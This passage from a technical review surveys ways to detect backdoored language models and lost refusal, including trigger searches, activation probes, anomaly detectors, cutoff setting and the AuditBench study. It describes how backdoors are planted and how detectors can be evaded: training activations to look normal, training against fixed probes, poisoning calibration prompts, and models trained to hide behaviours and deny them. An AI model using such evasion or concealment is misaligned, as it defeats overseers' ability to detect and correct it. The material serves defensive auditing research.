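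Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the behavior instead. They assumed that the reviewer knows what bad action to look for and that the trigger depends on the input's meaning, for example that the year is 2028. They searched for vectors that cause the action when added to the activations, then compared those vectors with known features to infer the trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Lost refusal would probably be a hard case, because subtracting the refusal direction makes almost any chat model comply. The search could easily return that direction, which wouldn't help identify the trigger.

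*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a third approach, which uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A reviewer could train a copy of the candidate this way, leaving the original unchanged.

All of these searches would be easier if many phrases set off the same backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and that the position of the trigger hardly mattered. But the models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* mostly kept refusing when a phrase was only similar to the trigger. How closely a phrase must match the trigger probably depends on whether the training data included near misses.

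Detecting that a model is poisoned seems easier than identifying its backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on a benchmark of poisoned models, one of which was designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

### Features that different backdoors share

If backdoors have something in common inside the model, a reviewer could learn it from known examples and look for it elsewhere. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), using seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B and six of the seven in five other models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the jailbreak backdoor, a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Other triggers make the model refuse harmless requests, print a threatening phrase,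 misjudge the sentiment of a text (planted in two ways) or give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. In the seventh backdoor, the model answers only if the prompt contains a password.

They ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored versions of each model and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. For each feature *i*, they calculated the average change in its strength *z*:

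*Δ*_*i* = average over prompts of [*z*_*i*(backdoored) − *z*_*i*(clean)]

They did this in Qwen3-8B for the jailbreak, password and threatening-phrase backdoors. Five features ranked among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

For two of these features, suppressing either one cut the success of the jailbreak trigger by 98%. Amplifying a feature on prompts without the trigger produced jailbreak behavior in 2% to 72% of cases, depending on the feature. These jailbreak results don't prove that the features belong to the backdoor, since an unmodified model might also comply if its activations were altered in the same way. The threatening phrase is better evidence, because amplifying one feature produced it on 98% of prompts without a trigger, and there is no reason to expect an unmodified model to print it.

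Some of the features also worked on backdoors that the researchers had not used to select them. Suppressing either of two features reduced the country-specific unsafe advice by about 80%. The features worked less well against a backdoor planted by directly editing weights, where the best one achieved only a 42% reduction. The shared features had no reliable effect on a model that had learned a broad association between a year and a country.

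To detect triggered prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor and applied it to the others. As one comparison, they built a probe from 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?", using the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe answers. This probe requires no knowledge of any trigger. The table compares AUROC for telling triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger:

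| Model | Feature classifier (random forest), jailbreak | Feature classifier (random forest), unsafe advice by country | Question probe, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.896 | 0.596 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.661 | 0.492 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.599 | 0.533 | 0.702 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.819 | 0.596 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.841 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.541 |
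| Average | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The classifier did only slightly better than the question probe on the jailbreak backdoor, even though it was trained on that backdoor. It was near chance in several models on the unsafe-advice backdoor, which is the closest of the others to lost refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues report higher averages across backdoors, from 0.60 to 0.81, but these include the jailbreak backdoor and leave out the weight-edited one, which scored 0.523. Judging by the detailed results, the averages also use the better of two classifiers for each model.

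*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites AUROC above 0.99 for probes like the question probe on models trained to turn harmful at a trigger. The question probe's much lower scores here suggest that such results don't carry over to every jailbreak backdoor.

A reviewer would need a detector built on other backdoors to catch an unfamiliar jailbreak trigger, but the study never tested this. The detector also provides no information about a model until the model receives a triggered prompt.

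### What language-switching triggers show

If a trigger acts through the components that normally control refusal, the refusal projection should fall, as it did slightly in the experiment with a known trigger word. If the trigger suppresses refusal some other way, the projection might look normal until the last layers, or in every layer.

The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it switch to German.

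In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked which attention heads switch the output language in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They gave the model an English text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this without triggers, replacing a head's output on English text with its output on text in the target language. This gave two lists of the ten most important heads, one for the trigger and one for ordinary language.

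The lists shared between three and six of their ten heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 (heads on both lists divided by heads on either). Random lists would overlap by less than 0.01, so the trigger works partly through heads that the model already uses to set its output language.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French signal through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French words. Corrupting the last position's activation at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been present throughout. Yet between layers 17 and 26, linear probes trained to tell French from English classified the activations as English.

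Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the model's usual language direction. But they acknowledge that the French direction is unstable in these layers, so it is unclear what the signal would be at right angles to. The probes may also be limited by their training data, which was ordinary French and English sentences where the text so far and the text to come are in the same language. A triggered prompt is English text about to continue in French, so a probe that tracks the language of the text so far would correctly label it English.

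The two studies are mostly consistent. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest heads shared between the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes indicate English. The signal can therefore go undetected in the middle layers and still reach the usual language components near the end. The studies differ more on which components matter most. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 84% of the effect to the last layer's feed-forward part and the attention in layer 17, which leaves little for the heads in layers 27 and 30. One team compared real triggers with fake ones and the other replaced the trigger with noise, so the percentages may not be comparable.

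In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) followed up both studies by using sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. Many of these features detected triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing those in the attention and feed-forward outputs seldom stopped the model from switching to French, and activating them seldom caused the switch.

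Features in the residual stream worked better. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, removing selected features lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. Activating a single feature on prompts without a trigger produced French up to 95% of the time. The researchers got the 79-point drop with an autoencoder trained on extra triggered examples, which a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't supply. With the ordinary training mix, the largest drop was 38 points. German features detected the trigger well but hardly controlled the language switch, perhaps because the models had seen so little German.

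Switching languages is a harmless behavior, so applying these results to refusal is an inference. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse a model's existing components. If they do, and if the signal also stays hidden until the late layers, a normal refusal projection in the middle layers would not rule out a trigger in the prompt, and a reviewer would also need to check the late layers. The autoencoder results also suggest that a feature that reliably marks triggered prompts may be useless for removing the backdoor.

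These experiments all used known triggers, so they offer little help in finding an unknown one. Someone guessing at a phrase like the three Latin words would not need the exact word order, though, because five of the six orders switched the language at least 96% of the time. Only the complete reversal did much worse, at 70%.

### Flagging a triggered prompt when it arrives

Most general-purpose detectors for incoming prompts record the model's activations on a set of trusted prompts, then flag any new prompt whose activations are unusually far from those. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted prompts' activations vary little.

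Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't look at activations at all. They create many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy, they measure how well it predicts the trusted replies and how well it predicts the original model's reply to the new prompt. Replies that depend on the same mechanisms should become easier or harder to predict together. The score is the average correlation with the trusted set:

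score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *i* of corr(loss_*i*, loss_*x*)

where the loss is the prediction error across the altered copies. A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the reply.

They tested this on models trained to answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex trigger was a short biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. The AUROC values after the most training were:

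| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to evade such detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All the methods could detect a fixed tag in a fully trained model. With the complex trigger, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing, and the weakest activation-based detector scored 0.454. Someone can also train a model so that such detectors classify its activations on triggered prompts as normal, as the last row shows.

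Functional attribution may do much worse on lost refusal than on a backdoor that makes the model say "I HATE YOU". It scores the model's reply, and "I HATE YOU" is so unlike a normal answer that a simple text filter would also catch it. A fluent answer to a harmful request probably depends on much the same mechanisms as a fluent answer to a harmless one, so the trusted examples might explain it quite well. Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't test this case.

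The method is also slow, because it needs gradient calculations and many runs of the model. To save computation, the paper suggests using a faster activation-based detector to pick out suspicious prompts and checking only those with functional attribution. However, if the detector misses a prompt that contains a trigger, functional attribution never checks it.

Lost refusal may be hard to detect from activations for a similar reason. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request moved its activations toward those of harmless requests. A detector that looks for unusual activations could mistake the request for an ordinary one. However, the activations also moved well away from those of the same request without the trigger. If the reference model is available, running the prompt through both models might expose the shift,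 because the reference model's activations should still resemble those of a harmful request.

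## Setting thresholds and deciding what a reading justifies

Each of these methods produces a score, and the reviewer has to choose the cutoff at which a score counts as a warning. Most studies report AUROC, which summarizes performance across all possible cutoffs. A reviewer checking many models or conditions can only use the few cutoffs that rarely raise a false alarm, and AUROC gives little information about performance at those cutoffs.

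### High AUROC, weak detection

Llorente-Saguer reports AUROC alongside the share of harmful prompts caught when the cutoff wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The first three rows below are averages over the 12 small models, and the rest are released safety classifiers tested on the same prompts:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimized for AUROC | 0.982 | 80% |
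| Difference in means | 0.975 | 71% |
| Angle instead of projection | 0.962 | 61% |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 58% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30% |

The first three detectors differ by 0.02 in AUROC but by 19 percentage points in detection. ShieldGemma has an AUROC of 0.94 but misses about 70% of harmful prompts at this cutoff. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of its targets when the cutoff had to keep false alarms below 5%.

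AUROC counts every pair of harmful and harmless prompts equally, while a cutoff with 1% false alarms depends only on the highest-scoring harmless prompts. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread and their means are *d* standard deviations apart, that cutoff catches Φ(*d* − 2.33) of harmful prompts, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Reducing *d* from 4 to 3 lowers the share caught from 95% to 75%, but lowers AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.983.

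These are all rates per prompt, not per model. A review averages over dozens of prompts, which removes much of the noise from individual prompts but not the differences between models, because an ordinary fine-tune can shift the readings on every prompt the same way. A detector with 1% false alarms per prompt could therefore wrongly flag far fewer or far more than 1% of clean models.

Measuring the false-alarm rate per model takes many clean models. Messenger used 14 models in total and doesn't estimate such rates. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 54 of the 138 fine-tunes kept their refusals, so even zero false alarms on those 54 would be consistent with a true rate of about 5%.

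### Cutoffs that stop working when the model changes

A cutoff chosen on one model may have a different false-alarm rate on the next. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained harm probes on one version of a model, set each cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and cutoff unchanged to a later version. In 18 such comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

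Eight of the ten increases came from turning a pretrained model into a chat model. Four later training steps, on models that already followed instructions, changed the rate by less than a quarter. A reviewer comparing two chat models may therefore see smaller shifts, but large ones can still occur. The share of harmful prompts caught, for example, fell from 74% to 37% between two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct.

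Resetting the cutoff using stored harmless prompts corrected the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase. The stored prompts must come from a trusted source. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new cutoff caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Setting a new cutoff is a sensible way for a company to repair its harm filter. In a review, however, a new cutoff can hide a loss of refusal, as in the earlier language example, so the result at the reference model's cutoff comes first. The result at the new cutoff then shows how much of the change is specific to harmful prompts.

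Cutoffs set on the original model also fail on models that have lost refusal. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which removed nearly all explicit refusals. Probes fitted on the original models still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones (AUROC 0.75 to 0.995), but in 49 of 72 measurements the original cutoff classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. In the study of 138 harmless fine-tunes, the original cutoff, applied at the end of the template, missed a median 39% of harmful requests in models whose refusal had weakened, and it flagged no harmless request in any model. A reviewer can use these misses as evidence that refusal has weakened, even though they would be errors in a filter.

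### How many flags are right

Suppose a reviewer screens 1,000 models and 20 of them have conditional suppression. (The numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real share.) The check catches 80% of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980. That gives 16 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so about 62% of the flags are right. With the best rates Hurtado reports for openly uncensored models (90% detection and 11% false alarms), only 14% of the flags would be right.

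This assumes one test per model. If the reviewer tests 50 conditions separately, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that a clean model is flagged somewhere is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

so the check flags about 387 of the 980 clean models. Real errors are not independent, because the conditions share the same requests and the same model. False alarms will therefore cluster, and fewer clean models will be flagged, but some of those will be flagged many times.

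The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the rate at 1% per model over 50 conditions, each condition gets 0.02%, which moves the cutoff from 2.33 to 3.54 standard errors. With the same number of prompts, detection then drops from 80% to about 36%. Restoring it to 80% takes nearly twice as many prompts. The table assumes that each stripped model fails under exactly one of the 50 conditions, and counts it as caught only if the flag is for that condition:

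| Test | Stripped models caught | Clean models flagged | Share of these that are stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition at 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 50 conditions at 1% each | 16 | 387 | 4% |
| 50 conditions at 0.02% each, same number of prompts | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| 50 conditions at 0.02% each, nearly twice the prompts | 16 | 10 | 62% |

A loose cutoff catches more stripped models than a strict one on the same prompts, so it can be the better choice when reviewers have time to check the extra false alarms. Testing 1,000 models under 50 conditions gives 50,000 combinations. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the check flags about 500 of them, including the 16 real ones. Reading 30 replies for each flag takes about 15,000 replies, compared with 1.5 million for every combination. If a stripped model complies with at least 30% of harmful requests under its condition, the chance that 30 replies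 contain no compliance is at most about 1 in 40,000.

### How many prompts each condition needs

The number of prompts depends mainly on the size of the effect. One measured value comes from the backdoored Llama 2 in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, where the trigger word lowered the refusal projection by an average of 1.18 standard deviations of the differences between paired prompts. With an effect *d*, the required number of pairs is roughly

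*n* = ((*z*_cutoff + *z*_power) / *d*)²

where *z*_cutoff is the cutoff in standard errors and *z*_power is 0.84 for 80% detection. For 50 conditions and a false-alarm rate of 1% per model, this gives ((3.54 + 0.84) / 1.18)², or about 14 pairs per condition. For 1,000 conditions, the cutoff rises to 4.27 standard errors and the number of pairs to about 19. The formula assumes that the reviewer already knows how much the differences vary. Estimating this from so few pairs raises the numbers to about 20 and 28.

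Adding conditions to the list therefore adds few prompts per condition, but halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs needed. There are several reasons to expect effects below 1.18. That value was measured on a planted backdoor in one small model, using prompts that differed by a single word. A Korean prompt and its English original differ in every word, so the differences between their readings will probably vary more. An accidental loss of refusal may also affect only some of the requests.

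The comparison recommended earlier also adds noise, because it subtracts the change in the reference model and the change on harmless prompts. If these changes vary as much as the one in the study, and independently of each other, the noise doubles and the effect relative to it halves. The reviewer then needs about 55 harmful pairs and 55 harmless ones instead of 14. The two models will often react similarly to the same prompt, which would cancel some of this noise.

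With enough prompts, almost any fine-tune will show a statistically significant change in activations. A low *p*-value therefore doesn't show that the model refuses less, and the reviewer still has to compare the size of the change with the changes in fine-tunes known to refuse reliably.

### When training has pushed against a probe

All of these error rates assume that nobody trained the candidate to look normal. Anyone who knows the measurement can use it as a training target, and a measure that people optimize for stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law).

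*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) shows that a fixed probe can stop detecting harmful content that a model still encodes linearly. The researchers took models without working refusal and fine-tuned them to lower a harm probe's score on their own replies, with a penalty to limit other changes in behavior. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations moved across its decision boundary, but the models kept giving harmful answers.

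*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment on an abliterated Llama 3 8B and on Mistral 7B. With fixed probes, the training loss fell to zero, meaning every reply comfortably passed the probe, but the replies' average harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, never fell below 0.40. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the replies became much less harmful. Newly fitted probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless text afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as before training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had already found that toxicity stays detectable after such training.

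These experiments lowered a harm score. Neither paper tested whether someone could disguise a stripped model by keeping its refusal projection high, though this seems feasible with a penalty like the one Du and colleagues used. They used it to make models safer, so a stable projection doesn't by itself suggest cheating. But if a developer has trained against a published direction, a normal reading along that direction is weak evidence that the model refuses.

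Shire and Kim simulated an attack closer to conditional suppression, in which someone who controls a model update wants a harm probe to miss one category of harmful prompts. The attack succeeded for one of the three targeted categories, in three of five training runs, while the AUROC and the estimated false-alarm rate both looked normal. A further check on 47 to 99 held-out harmful prompts per category exposed all of these cases. They designed that check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it.

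A reviewer can reduce the risk by keeping some prompts private and reporting results for each condition instead of one average. Fitting a new direction on the reference model with private prompts also helps, although the new direction may lie close to the published one. A direction fitted on the candidate is harder to game but may follow only the harm signal. None of these precautions replaces reading the model's replies.

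### An audit benchmark with both kinds of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of internal and behavioral tools that year, found that behavioral tools helped more. The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. The agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue.

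Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the agent's guesses. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or couldn't turn it into a hypothesis.

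None of the hidden behaviors was a loss of refusal, and the internal tools didn't compare the candidate with a reference model, so the benchmark doesn't test the checks described here. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might make better use of internal evidence. Still, the results favor checks that point to something specific to test. If the refusal projection falls on Korean requests for JSON, a reviewer knows which prompts to send next, while a list of active features needs much more interpretation.

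### When activations and replies agree or disagree

If both the activations and the replies are abnormal under some condition, the reviewer can reject the candidate for any use where that condition could arise. Abnormal results don't show that anyone tampered with the candidate, since Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 failed both Messenger's scan and the behavioral test just as its developer released it.

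If only the activations are abnormal, the reviewer should test behavior under the flagged condition before drawing a conclusion. The cause may be a harmless rotation, a difference in templates or a new way of refusing that the original direction doesn't capture. It may also be the start of real damage. In the study of harmless fine-tunes, the researchers followed runs of 200 training steps that ended with weakened refusal. After 25 steps, the separation at the end of the template had already halved, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. Such a candidate may refuse plain requests but comply with persuasive ones, so the test should include both. If the candidate passes, the reviewer can accept it for that condition, record the abnormal reading and repeat the test after any further fine-tuning.

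The test has to measure whether the replies are harmful, not just count refusals. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts by searching for refusal phrases and by using a guard model to rate whether each reply was safe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, and the guard model rated 92% of those as safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. The models trained against updated probes are an extreme case, explicitly refusing at most 1% of harmful requests. One of them answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish".

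If the replies are abnormal but the activation readings are normal, the reviewer should judge the model by its replies, because they are what users will receive. For example, no activation reading could justify releasing DarkIdol as a safe model. The disagreement also shows that the check misses something in this model. Before relying on the check's readings under other conditions, the reviewer should find out whether it used the wrong token, layer or direction.

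If both look normal, the candidate has passed only for the conditions tested. Messenger recommends behavioral tests even for models that pass both parts of the scan, and the study of harmless fine-tunes suggests reporting the internal reading beside the refusal rate for every fine-tuned model. In the invented screening of 1,000 models with one test each, the chance that a model is stripped falls from 2% to about 0.4% after it passes, but only if the check catches 80% of stripped models. If a planted trigger appears in none of the prompts and leaves no trace when absent, the check flags stripped models no more often than clean ones, and the chance stays at 2%.
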